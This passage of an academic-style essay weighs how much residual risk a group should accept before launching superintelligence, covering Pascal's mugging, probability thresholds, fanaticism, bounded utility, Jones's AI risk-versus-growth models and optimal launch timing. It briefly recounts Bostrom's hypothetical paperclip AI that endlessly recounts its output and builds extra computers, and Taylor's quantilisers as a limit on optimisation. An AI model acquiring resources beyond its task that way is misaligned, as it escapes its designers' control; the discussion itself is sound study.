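The economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty aimed more directly at the mugger, and *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky 2013) develops it. If N people exist, only a few of them can each be in a position to decide the fate of all N, so a person picked at random has a chance of at most a few in N of being in that position. Multiplying this probability by the N lives at stake cancels out N. The mugger therefore gains nothing by naming a bigger number, and the value of his offer depends only on the strength of his evidence.

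Yudkowsky worried that the penalty might make people unable to learn. He imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). When the victim refuses, the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers. The victim still refuses, because no human could see enough evidence to overcome a prior probability of one in a googolplex. Later the same person rejects a simple physical theory that fits all the astronomical data, because it would let our descendants create a googolplex of people and so give us too much influence.

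The penalty is far milder for stakes that fit inside the visible universe. Yudkowsky supposes it could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that the hundred billion people who have lived so far might decide its fate. The penalty then gives a prior probability of about one in 10⁶⁸. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so 226 bits would offset it. For a future of 10²³ lives, the prior is about one in 10¹¹, which takes only 37 bits to offset. He thinks ordinary experience could supply this much evidence, since our eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. He found no better rule than this penalty combined with the one for complexity.

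But a million bits a second measures how much we see, not how strongly what we see favours one hypothesis over another. We learn from looking around that we live on Earth at an early date, and we would see exactly the same if humanity were about to die out. Evidence that the future is large has to come from elsewhere, such as astronomy, and evidence that we can influence it has to come from knowing how a launch could fail.

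Both penalties apply to the size of the prize or to our influence over it, so neither gives a reason to lower the residual error. A commenter on Yudkowsky's original post made this point using the example of the physicists who calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They could not skip the calculation by assuming that so many deaths must be improbable, because greater harm doesn't make an event less likely. Yudkowsky later regretted coining the phrase "Pascal's mugging" because people had started using it for any high-stakes proposal, whether or not its probability was low.

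In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story by having a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes in his probability estimates. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but Pascal can't tell which is which. Whatever he guesses, the true average is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. A mugger asks for his guess, then promises enough happy days that, by that guess, Pascal can expect 1.5 days back for every day he gives up.

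If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the true expected return is about 0.75 days, so he should refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the true expected return is over 7,500 days. He should therefore plan to refuse muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less honest. Allowing for error changes which offers he should accept, but he should still accept a large enough one. Allowing for error can also make a group more willing to act on a tiny estimate, if the group thinks the estimate is too low.

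### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton defend a simpler answer, treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. This would give the group a stopping rule. Suppose the group ignores any chance of one in a million or less and, as before, halves a 2 percent error every year. The fourteenth year removes 1.2 chances in a million and the fifteenth only 0.6, so the group should launch after 14 years. The answer is the same whether 10²³ or 10³⁸ lives are at stake, so the residual error no longer has to approach zero as the stakes grow.

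The main difficulty is choosing the threshold. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's illustrative threshold of one in 10³⁰ would keep the same group refining for 94 years. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) tries to derive a threshold from an assumption that expected utility theory already makes, but accepts that the choice would still be a bit arbitrary.

A threshold for ignoring small probabilities must also specify whether it applies to each risk separately or to the total. Suppose engineers list a thousand separate ways in which the launch could fail, each with a probability of one in a million. The group may ignore each of these on its own, but not the residual error of about one in a thousand that they add up to. If the threshold applied to each risk separately, describing a larger risk in more detail could lead the group to ignore it, because engineers could always divide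 it into smaller ones, for instance by listing a faulty valve separately for each hour in which it might stick.

The same problem arises when the group divides its work into steps. Suppose the group that halves its error every year decides week by week whether to continue. A week's work removes about 1.3 percent of the remaining error, and after about eight years that reduction is smaller than one in a million. The group then launches with an error of about 76 in a million, compared with 1.2 in a million if it had decided year by year, although the only difference is how often it reviews the decision.

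The group can avoid the first version of the problem by adding up all the ways to fail and comparing the total with the threshold. Kosonen examines several theories of this kind, including tail discounting, which ranks possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, however many separate events the slice contains. On this view, the group can stop once its total residual error falls below the threshold, and the length of its steps doesn't matter.

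Adding up the risks is harder when many people decide separately. Suppose a thousand engineers could each remove one chance in a million of failure. If each ignores a contribution that small, together they leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure that all of them would want to remove. Kosonen discusses such conflicts as each-we dilemmas, and considers whether people should judge their acts by the difference they make together.

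She also asks whether a trader could exploit someone who ignores small probabilities. Decision theorists call a series of trades that leads to a sure loss a *money pump*. Suppose the group owns a safety device that is useful only if the system has a certain flaw. There is a 5 percent chance that inspectors will find the flaw, and the device would then prevent one catastrophe in 100,000 launches. Before the inspection, the device therefore has a one-in-two-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and the group ignores chances that small. A trader offers to take the device and pay the group $1,000 if the inspectors find the flaw, and charges one dollar for the exchange. The group accepts.

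If the inspectors find nothing, the group has lost a dollar. If they find the flaw, the device has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That is above the threshold, so the group badly wants the device back, and the trader returns it for the $1,000 and one more dollar. Either way, the group ends up where it would have been without trading, but poorer.

The group could refuse the first trade because it foresees the second, but then it would be acting on a probability it had decided to ignore. It could also make the first trade and resolve never to buy the device back, but then it would launch a flawed system without a device it considers well worth having. Kosonen calls this kind of money pump a difficult challenge for those who discount small probabilities. The problem is especially awkward for a group that is refining its system, because inspections keep moving probabilities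 across the threshold.

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, would give up the precise threshold. He sees decision theory as a tool that stops working below some vague level of probability, where people may reasonably disregard its results. Yetter-Chappell objected that this leaves open what to do in such cases, and that any complete set of dispositions will still have one of the unwelcome features Schwitzgebel hoped to avoid. Schwitzgebel answered that it is reasonable not to commit oneself in advance. That may be a good answer to a mugger, but a group preparing a launch needs a stopping rule, which is a commitment made in advance.

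### Accepting recklessness

Perhaps Pascal was right to pay the mugger. Recklessness, also called fanaticism, is the view that for any sure finite good and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the sure good. Few people find this view attractive, but Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that the alternatives are unattractive too, and Hayden Wilkinson defends recklessness outright in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022).

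*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines Wilkinson's argument about a group that can either save one life for sure or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving N lives. The group isn't reckless, so it saves the one life however large N is. It is also uncertain how much good there was in some distant place and time that it can't affect, such as ancient India.

For any level t of total good in the world, including ancient India, saving one life lifts the total past t only if the background total was already within one life of t. Winning the gamble lifts it past t if the background was anywhere within N lives of t. If N is large enough and the group's uncertainty about the background is spread widely enough, this wider range more than makes up for the one-in-a-million odds, and the gamble gives the total a better chance of passing each level t.

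According to a principle called *stochastic dominance*, an option is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. So the group should prefer the gamble. Yet it knows that if historians told it exactly how much good there was in ancient India, it would go back to saving the one life, whatever they reported. Wilkinson thinks accepting recklessness is better than choosing in this way.

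The argument needs a principle of *reflection*, which says that if an option would be no better whatever you learned, it is no better now. Russell objects that reflection conflicts with recklessness. If recklessness is true, one can design a lottery whose prizes grow so fast that a ticket is better than any prize it could win. Suppose there are two such tickets from separate draws, and every prize on the first is increased by one life. The first ticket is then better by stochastic dominance. But whatever the first ticket wins, the group would rather have the second, whose draw is still to come, so by reflection the first ticket isn't better. A defender of recklessness therefore can't keep both reflection and stochastic dominance, and Wilkinson's argument relies on both.

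Russell finds the same fault in an argument from Beckstead and Thomas, which assumes that people we can't affect make no difference to which option is better. Suppose lottery W pays 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Lotteries X and Y each pay one life fewer at the same odds, so W is better than either. If distant people make no difference, playing W here and again in a distant galaxy must be better than playing X here and Y there. But Russell uses an extra coin toss to link X and Y so that they always pay the same total as two copies of W.

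The prizes in these lotteries have no upper limit, while the supercluster can hold only so many people. Russell argues that anyone who dismisses the lotteries for this reason loses Wilkinson's argument along with the objection, because that argument also relies on infinite cases. He shows that restricted versions of the same principles still support recklessness, but he doesn't claim to know whether recklessness is true, and he writes that "all of the consistent views that emerge are very strange."

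Even a group that accepts recklessness doesn't have to refine forever, because it could also lose the future at stake by waiting. If another year of refining lowers the chance of a failed launch by one in 54 billion but adds a one-in-a-billion chance of losing that same future before launch, a reckless group should launch.

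## Does a ceiling on utility solve the problem?

A group that rejects recklessness needs another way to keep vast prizes from determining its choices. It could adopt *bounded utility*, which puts a ceiling on the utility of any outcome. A future of 10³⁸ lives might then be hardly better than one of 10²³, and past some point larger stakes would no longer justify more refining.

### The devil's tickets

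Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that God grants a dying person one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange the year for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to exchange that ticket for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by 10 and cuts its probability by only 0.1 percent, so each looks like an excellent deal. The person makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

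A theory of how to rank gambles can treat the devil's offers in three ways. It can be reckless and endorse trading certainty for almost no chance at all. It can be *timid* and reject some trade that slightly lowers the probability, no matter how much the devil raises the payoff. Or it can violate *transitivity*, the principle that whenever one option beats another, it also beats everything that the other one beats. Each ticket could then be better than the one before, even though the last is worse than the first.

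There is no fourth option, because for someone who isn't timid, a large enough payoff always makes up for a slight fall in probability. The devil can therefore lower the probability step by step until it is as close to zero as he likes, and by transitivity the last ticket is better than the first. Giving up transitivity would not help much in choosing a launch date, because a group could prefer each date to the one before and still prefer the first date to the last.

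For anyone who maximises expected value, timidity is the same as a ceiling on utility. Without a ceiling, the devil can always offer a payoff good enough to make up for the lost 0.1 percent. But suppose utility can't exceed 1 and the payoff on the current ticket has a utility of 0.9995. No new payoff can justify the trade, because 0.999 × 1 is less than 0.9995.

A simple function with a ceiling of 1 is

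u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/s),

where x is the size of the payoff and s sets how quickly utility approaches the ceiling. Someone who values years of life in this way, with s at 1,000 years, takes the devil's first four trades and refuses the fifth. That leaves a ticket for 10,000 years that works 99.6 percent of the time, which seems a sensible place to stop.

Diminishing returns don't guarantee a ceiling. Logarithmic utility, for example, rises more and more slowly but never stops rising. Someone with logarithmic utility would stop after about 1,000 of these trades, but the devil could get them trading again by making the payoffs grow faster. Beckstead and Thomas find the same problem in a theory that lets cautious people give an unlikely gain less weight than its probability. Unless utility has a ceiling, a large enough gain can make up for the lower weight, however small it is.

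### How much risk a ceiling allows

If losing everything again has utility 0, launching is better than never launching as long as the residual error is below

1 − u(now)/u(prize).

With a ceiling of 1, this limit can never exceed 1 − u(now), so it no longer approaches 100 percent as the prize grows. Once the prize's utility is close to the ceiling, a larger prize hardly changes the limit.

The limit then depends mostly on how good things already are. With the function above, someone who already has 10s has a utility of about 0.99995 and should refuse any gain, even an infinite one, that adds more than about 0.0045 percent to the risk of losing everything. Someone whose present utility is 0.1 should accept a risk of nearly 90 percent for a large enough prize. Their limits differ by a factor of about 20,000, even though they have the same utility function and face the same launch.

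So people can need near-certainty even if utility has a ceiling, but only if they already have nearly everything worth having, while people who are badly off should gamble.

### Reasons to believe in a ceiling

Another argument for a ceiling comes from *dominance*, here the principle that replacing every possible result of a lottery with something better makes the lottery better. The online essay *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* gives a short proof that unbounded utility violates this principle.

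If each prize in an endless series is more than twice as good as the last, anyone who holds one would gladly swap it for a coin toss between nothing and the next. A lottery pays nothing with probability 1/2, the first prize with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8, and so on. Each player then swaps their result for a coin toss. A player who won nothing tosses for the first prize, one who won the first prize tosses for the second, and so on.

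Every player is better off after the swap. But the chance of ending with nothing is still 1/2, the chance of the first prize is still 1/4, and every other chance is also unchanged. The lottery after the swap is therefore the same as the original, so it would have to be better than itself.

The proof needs a lottery with infinitely many possible prizes. Several readers of the essay would rather exclude such lotteries, or assume that very good outcomes are unlikely enough to keep expected utility finite. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker 1993) had already extended the standard foundations of expected utility to any distribution with a finite mean, without requiring a ceiling.

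Even if the proof succeeds, it doesn't show where the ceiling is. If utility counts lives and the stars can support only so many, utility has a ceiling, but one too high to weaken the case for near-certainty at all. A ceiling weakens that case only if it is low enough that a future of 10²³ lives is hardly better than a far smaller one, and showing that it is that low requires an ethical argument. The essay calls giving up unbounded utility by far the easiest way out, but notes that unbounded utility describes what someone prefers, and that it isn't clear people can reject their preferences because they are inconvenient.

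### What a ceiling costs

Beckstead and Thomas doubt that a low ceiling is plausible when the payoff is other people's lives. They imagine a mechanism that saves 1,000 people if someone draws the golden ticket in a raffle, which has a 10 percent chance of happening. An improved version saves 10,000 people, but 1 percent of the time it malfunctions and saves only 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions.

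Each version seems clearly better than the last because it saves ten times as many people when it works and only one fewer when it malfunctions. After 1,000 changes, the mechanism has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. If the value of saving 1,000 lives is within 1 percent of the ceiling, the final version can't be better than the original, so at least one of the changes must have made the mechanism worse.

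A ceiling on the value of the whole world also lets distant events affect what we should do here. The exponential function avoids the simplest form of this problem, in which b lives exist elsewhere whatever we do. Those lives multiply every difference we can make by the same factor, e^(−b/s), so the ranking of our options stays the same. But the ranking can change if the lives elsewhere depend on the same chance event as our own success.

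Suppose that a distant galaxy will hold 10s lives if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Our first option creates as many lives here as we like if the coin lands heads. Our second creates 10s lives only if the coin lands tails and a further unlikely condition holds, a total probability of 0.003 percent. Without the distant galaxy, the first option would be more than 16,000 times as good. With the galaxy, the second is better, because its expected utility is 0.500007 and the first option's is at most 0.5. If the coin lands heads, the galaxy alone brings the world so close to the ceiling that the lives we create add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas construct a case with the same structure and find it hard to believe that places beyond our influence could matter so much.

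A ceiling doesn't eliminate strange long shots either. In another of their examples, the historians of a utopia are almost certain that its past was as good as its present, but they can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the records are accurate, the world's value is already near the ceiling and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing, whereas if the conspiracy is real, the world's value is far below the ceiling and helping a few people adds much more. Someone who accepts a ceiling may therefore prefer an act that helps a few people only if the conspiracy is real to one that helps everyone only if it isn't.

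### Growth against extinction

These objections are weaker when the payoff is a richer life for people who are already comfortable. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for the economic growth that AI might bring. He gives a year of life with consumption c the utility

ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

where γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is greater than 1, utility can never exceed ū. If γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, which has no ceiling. Being dead has utility 0.

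Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. In his first model, each year of running an advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of killing everyone. With logarithmic utility, society should run it for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a 33 percent risk of extinction. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, society shouldn't use the AI in either case.

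His second model is closer to the launch, because the whole risk comes at once when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for faster growth or for a *singularity*, which Jones models as immediate infinite consumption.

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, mortality halved |
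|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, the ceiling is 7 and present utility is 6. If consumption would otherwise stay at its present level, the limit for a singularity is 1 − 6/7, or about 14 percent. But ordinary growth would gradually bring people closer to the ceiling anyway, which halves the limit to 7.1 percent. In an online discussion, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, one reader objected that this result is close to an assumption of the model, since people who care little about enormously good futures won't accept much risk to reach them. The objection is fair for consumption, but the effect of mortality is less obvious.

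Jones puts a ceiling on how good a year can be, but not on how many years people can live. Longer lives therefore don't lose value the way extra consumption does. He discounts the future at 1 percent a year, and mortality adds another 1 percent. Halving mortality lowers the total from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which makes the future worth a third more. That gain justifies a 25 percent risk of extinction, even if consumption never rises.

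Giving the future more weight makes this effect stronger. Jones lowers the discount rate so that the total rate is 0.55 percent a year at present mortality and 0.05 percent at half that mortality. Halving mortality then makes the future eleven times as valuable. If the singularity also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to about 91 percent when γ is 2 or 3.

If mortality stays the same, the lower discount rate has the opposite effect. With γ at 2, the limit falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears. This happens because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway, and reaching it sooner is worth almost nothing compared with an endless future. So even with a ceiling on each year's utility, the right amount of caution can range from requiring near-certainty to accepting a very large risk, depending on how people add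 up the years and what the launch would change.

These limits concern whether to launch at all. Jones notes that waiting might be better if the risk can still be reduced, but his model leaves this choice out. His slides *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) consider the cost of reducing the risk. They also summarise the 2024 published version of the earlier paper, giving a limit of 2 percent or less when γ is 2 or 3, and about 25 percent if AI halves mortality.

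Jones again uses a utility function with a ceiling, and at first he counts only people now alive. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. He ran 10 million simulations in which the risk of extinction without any spending was between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending on reducing that risk averaged 8.1 percent of national output. In about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. When he added modest concern for future generations, the average rose to 18.4 percent. There can therefore be strong reasons to refine even with a ceiling on utility, though they no longer depend on astronomical stakes.

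### Losses without a floor

When γ is greater than 1, the consumption term in Jones's function has a ceiling, but it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. This never matters in his models, where consumption only grows. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) considers the possibility that consumption collapses, and asks how much people should give up today to guarantee themselves one extra unit of consumption in the future.

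The extra unit is worth most in the outcomes where people have least. If economic growth followed a bell curve of known width, these outcomes would be so unlikely that the expected value of the extra unit would stay finite. But people have to estimate the width from limited data, and allowing for that uncertainty gives a distribution with *fat tails*, in which the probability of outcomes shrinks far more slowly as they become more extreme.

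Suppose consumption falls to e^(−z) of its present level. In the fat tail, the probability shrinks like a power of z, while with γ = 2 the value of an extra unit of consumption grows like e^(2z). If the power is 10, going from z = 10 to z = 20 divides the probability by about 1,000 and multiplies the value by nearly 500 million. Worse outcomes therefore contribute more and more to the expected value, which has no limit. Collecting more data raises the power, but the value still eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks.

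To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He derives it from how much people would pay to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. The minimum is about 1 percent of present consumption if avoiding such a catastrophe is worth 100 years of consumption per person, and 0.1 percent if it is worth 1,000 years. In his *dismal theorem*, the expected value of the extra unit grows without limit as the value of avoiding the catastrophe does.

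In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objects to a utility function with no floor because it implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is one in 10^1,000,000. He would treat almost complete loss of consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, just as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

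He also doubts that the tails are fat enough. Using ten-year falls in output across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he estimated how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. At a typical estimate, the theorem would require γ to be at least 4, which is more risk aversion than people normally show. These national data aren't strong evidence about a global catastrophe, because a ruined country can still trade with the rest of the world and receive its help.

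*Testing the dismal theorem* applied a statistical test to three climate models' estimates of the harm from carbon emissions. Two of the models did not support the theorem, while the third did at low discount rates. In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) reviewed the wider debate and judged the objection to the utility function the most robust. He thought Weitzman's argument could be extended to meet most of the others.

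One of those others is that an infinite value for the first unit saved doesn't justify saving everything. If people can put aside some consumption with complete certainty, their consumption can never fall to zero, so the value of saving more becomes finite. Millner agrees but points out that climate policies don't offer such certainty. Neither does refining, which may lower the chance of ruin without removing it.

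A floor removes the infinity, but the result depends on how low the floor is. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman replied that even with a limit on how far temperatures could rise, the only limit on the harm would be something like the value of civilisation. He thought Nordhaus's objection helped his own case, because it showed how much the usual results depend on the choice of utility function.

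Millner adds that society's loss can be unbounded even if every person's loss is bounded. Suppose half of the people assign a catastrophe a loss of 2, a quarter assign it 4, an eighth assign it 8, and so on without end. Each group adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite. No real population has infinitely many groups, but the example shows how a few very fearful people could determine the result.

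In the launch example, losing everything has utility 0, so utility already has a floor and the dismal theorem doesn't apply. It could apply if a failed launch might lead to something much worse than extinction, such as a future full of suffering. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on badness even less plausible than a limit on goodness, since another year of misery doesn't seem to matter less when many have come before it.

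### The machine that never stops counting

An agent whose utility has both a ceiling and a floor can still have no reason to stop refining. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. We can assign a utility of 1 to success and 0 to failure, so no outcome is worth more to the AI than success. After making the paperclips, it counts them. It can't be completely certain of the count, so it counts them again, inspects each one repeatedly, and builds more computers to check its own reasoning.

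Suppose the chance of a mistake is 1 percent after the first count, and each further count that agrees divides it by 100. The second count adds 0.0099 to the machine's expected utility, and the third adds 0.000099. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so if counting has no downside, the machine should never stop, even though the ceiling on its utility is as low as anyone could reasonably ask for.

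The machine would stop counting if each count used up some utility. If each used up a billionth of the utility of success, for example, the machine would stop after five counts, with a one in 10 billion chance of error.

The ceiling is more useful in the launch example, because it keeps a growing prize from making every loss from delay look negligible. Suppose each year of refining lowers utility by one ten-thousandth of the maximum, and the group again halves a 2 percent chance of error every year. The seventh year reduces that chance by about 1.6 in 10,000 and the eighth by only 0.8, so the group should launch after seven years. The answer is the same for any prize whose utility is close to the ceiling.

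If the group lost nothing by refining, it would be in a worse position than the machine, whose paperclips already exist. For any launch date, a later one would be better, and a group that always chose the later date would never launch and never win the prize. Even a low ceiling on utility would not prevent this, because it happens with small prizes as well as astronomical ones.

Another way to make the machine stop is to have it *satisfice*, the economist Herbert Simon's word for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A satisficing machine might accept any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of producing exactly a million paperclips, and counting them once might then be enough. But Bostrom points out that the plan most likely to succeed also passes this test and may be the first one the machine finds. If so, the machine would keep counting as before.

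"Launch once the estimated residual error is below 1 percent" is a satisficing rule too. It specifies when to stop but gives no reason for setting the limit at 1 percent. It can also lead the group to miss easy improvements. A group with an error of 0.9 percent would launch today, even if another week of work would safely reduce the error to 0.1 percent.

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilising*, which limits how hard a machine pursues its goal. The designers start with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a human worker might take, and the probability of each. A 10 percent quantiliser ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best tenth, weighted by their original probabilities. This makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was originally. If a worker has a one-in-a-million chance of turning the factory into a giant counting machine,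 the quantiliser has at most a one-in-100,000 chance.

This protection depends on how safe the ordinary behaviour is. If people preparing a launch in the usual way have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a 10 percent quantiliser could have a 10 percent chance. For the first launch of its kind, there may be no usual way to copy.

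## Does waiting put the same prize at risk?

While a group is still refining, a war, a pandemic or a permanent ban could take away its prize. The group would then lose as much by waiting too long as by launching badly. A larger prize increases both losses in the same proportion, so the group may have a reason to stop refining even if utility is unbounded.

### The best moment to launch

A small model shows when to stop. So far r has stood for the residual error. From here on, e is the residual error and r is the yearly rate at which refining reduces it. If the error starts at e₀, then after t years it is

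e = e₀ × exp(−rt),

where exp(−rt) is the fraction left after t years of steady decline at rate r. When r is 0.1, the error halves about every seven years. Waiting has a hazard rate of k, so the prize has a chance of exp(−kt) of surviving for t years. The group wins V only if the prize survives the wait and the launch then works. The expected value of launching after t years is therefore

V × exp(−kt) × (1 − e₀ × exp(−rt)).

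Now suppose the group considers waiting slightly longer. Refining removes error at a rate of r × e. The prize disappears at a rate of k, but that matters only if the launch would have worked, which has probability 1 − e. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

r × e > k × (1 − e).

As the error falls, the left side shrinks and the right side grows. The best moment comes when they are equal, which happens when

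e = k / (k + r).

Setting the derivative of the expected value to zero gives the same answer. If the error is already below this level, the group should launch at once. V cancels from both sides of the comparison, so the answer is the same for 10²³ lives as for 10³⁸.

Suppose the error starts at 10 percent, r is 0.1, and a background risk of 0.1 percent a year threatens the whole prize. The group should launch when the error reaches 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1 percent, which takes 23 years. Its chance of winning is then 96.7 percent, compared with 90 percent if it launches immediately. If it insists on an error of one in a billion, it has to wait 184 years, and its chance of winning falls to 83 percent, which is worse than if it had launched without refining at all.

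Smaller mistakes about the launch date matter much less. Launching ten years too early lowers the chance of winning by 0.7 percentage points, and launching ten years too late lowers it by 0.4.

Bostrom cites Binder's earlier model of this trade-off for AI, published in 2021. Binder lets the hazard and the chance of success change over time in any way, and finds that a group should launch when the proportional growth rate of the chance of success equals the hazard rate. With a steady hazard and steady progress, this again gives k / (k + r). Binder counts only the probability of reaching a good future, so the size of the prize is not part of the model.

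Binder concluded that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. That is right for some plausible rates, but the tolerated error depends heavily on them. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, it is 1 percent if r is 0.1 and 3.2 percent if r is 0.03. The tolerated error also depends on whose survival counts. A government that sees a 1 percent chance each year of its own destruction would tolerate an error of 9 percent, even if the risk to humanity is far lower.

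### What a larger prize changes

V cancels completely only because everything in the model grows with it. Refining also takes money, which doesn't. If it costs c a year, measured in the same units as V, the tolerated error becomes

(k + c/V) / (k + r).

In the example with a 1 percent tolerated error, a yearly cost of a thousandth of the prize would raise the tolerated error to 2 percent. A larger prize would then justify more refining, because c/V, the yearly cost as a share of the prize, would shrink. But the tolerated error would never fall below 0.99 percent, however large the prize became.

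The group may also have a good life while it waits, which it would lose if the launch failed. If that life is worth u a year, the tolerated error is

(k − u/V) / (k + r).

Here a larger prize makes the group less cautious. A prize worth 2,000 years of present life justifies a 0.5 percent chance of error, and one worth 10,000 years justifies 0.9 percent. With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, present life would last 1,000 years on average, so the group should never launch for a prize worth less than 1,000 years.

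In both cases, as the stakes grow without limit, the residual error at which the group should stop approaches k / (k + r). That limit approaches zero only if k does. Bostrom finds a similar levelling-off when he varies the quality of life after a launch. Once that life is much better than the present one, making it 1,000 or 10,000 times better hardly changes the best launch date.

### How fast the galaxies move out of reach

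Even if the group faced no other danger, waiting would lose part of the prize, because the accelerating expansion of space carries distant galaxies beyond the reach of anything sent from Earth. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the current limit of reach at 16.5 billion light years, with about 20 billion galaxies inside it.

This radius shrinks by about one light year a year. Volume varies with the cube of the radius, so the reachable volume shrinks each year by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or 1.8 in 10¹⁰. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or 2 in 10¹⁰, and puts the loss at about three galaxies a year. The proportion lost each year is much the same for spacecraft travelling at between 2 and 100 percent of the speed of light.

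If this is the only loss, k is 1 in 5 billion. With the same starting error and rate of refining as before, the group should launch after 177 years, when the error is about 2 in a billion. By then about 530 galaxies will have moved out of reach, compared with an expected loss of 2 billion from launching at once. Ord reaches the same rule directly, writing that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by one part in 5 billion.

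Ord's figures imply that reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 50 million years, consistent with the estimate of over 10 million years in *Astronomical Waste*.

An alternative measure of the loss is wasted starlight. Stars radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, and Ord points out that this loss would be insignificant if settlers could use a reasonable share of the energy in ordinary matter. Even if k were one in a billion, as in the earlier example of a billion-year future, the launch would come only 16 years sooner. When k is small and r is 0.1, multiplying k by ten changes the best date by about 23 years.

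This insensitivity is useful because the cosmology is unsettled. Ord assumes that dark energy, the name for whatever drives the acceleration, has a constant density. A review, *ΛCDM* (2025), reports evidence that this density varies, at 3 to 4 standard deviations, and *Beyond j=1* (2026) gives about the same figure.

In the model that best fits these data, the acceleration eventually ends. Ord notes that if space kept expanding without accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could reach, so delay might lose even less. Some other forms of dark energy would tear galaxies and even atoms apart within a finite time, which would be a reason to hurry.

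### When failure is worse than losing the prize

A failed launch may do harm beyond losing the prize. It might lead to a future full of suffering, for example. Let L be this added loss, and suppose for now that losing the prize while waiting does no such further harm. The expected value of launching after t years is then

exp(−kt) × [V − e(V + L)],

and the tolerated error becomes

kV / ((k + r)(V + L)).

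The tolerated error is now the earlier result, k / (k + r), multiplied by V / (V + L), which is the highest error at which launching beats never launching. If the loss L equals the prize V, the tolerated error halves from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and the group waits seven more years. If L is 99 times V, the tolerated error is one in 10,000, and the wait grows from 23 to 69 years. Multiplying both V and L by a trillion changes neither the tolerated error nor the wait, so near-certainty is justified only if the loss is enormous compared with the prize.

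But a catastrophe during the wait could do more than destroy the prize. If it does further harm M, V + M replaces V in the formula's numerator. When M equals L, the extra harms cancel and the answer is again k / (k + r). Someone who fears that a failed launch would create a terrible future therefore has to ask whether a war or dictatorship during the delay might create one too.

A strict limit on error makes more sense for particle colliders. Suppose physicists think an experiment might destroy the world, and its results are worth a millionth of the world's remaining value. The experiment does nothing to protect the world from other dangers. With k at 0.1 percent and r at 0.1, the tolerated error is about one in 100 million. Launching superintelligence is different if the vast future at stake is also the prize, because a catastrophe during the wait would destroy that future too.

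### What the hazard includes

Any risk of losing the prize before the launch counts toward k. A disaster that would destroy half of the prize's value adds half its yearly probability to k.

Natural extinction is the least disputed part. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that its yearly chance is below one in 870,000, based on the record of large natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species. At that upper limit, the group would tolerate a one in 87,000 chance of error.

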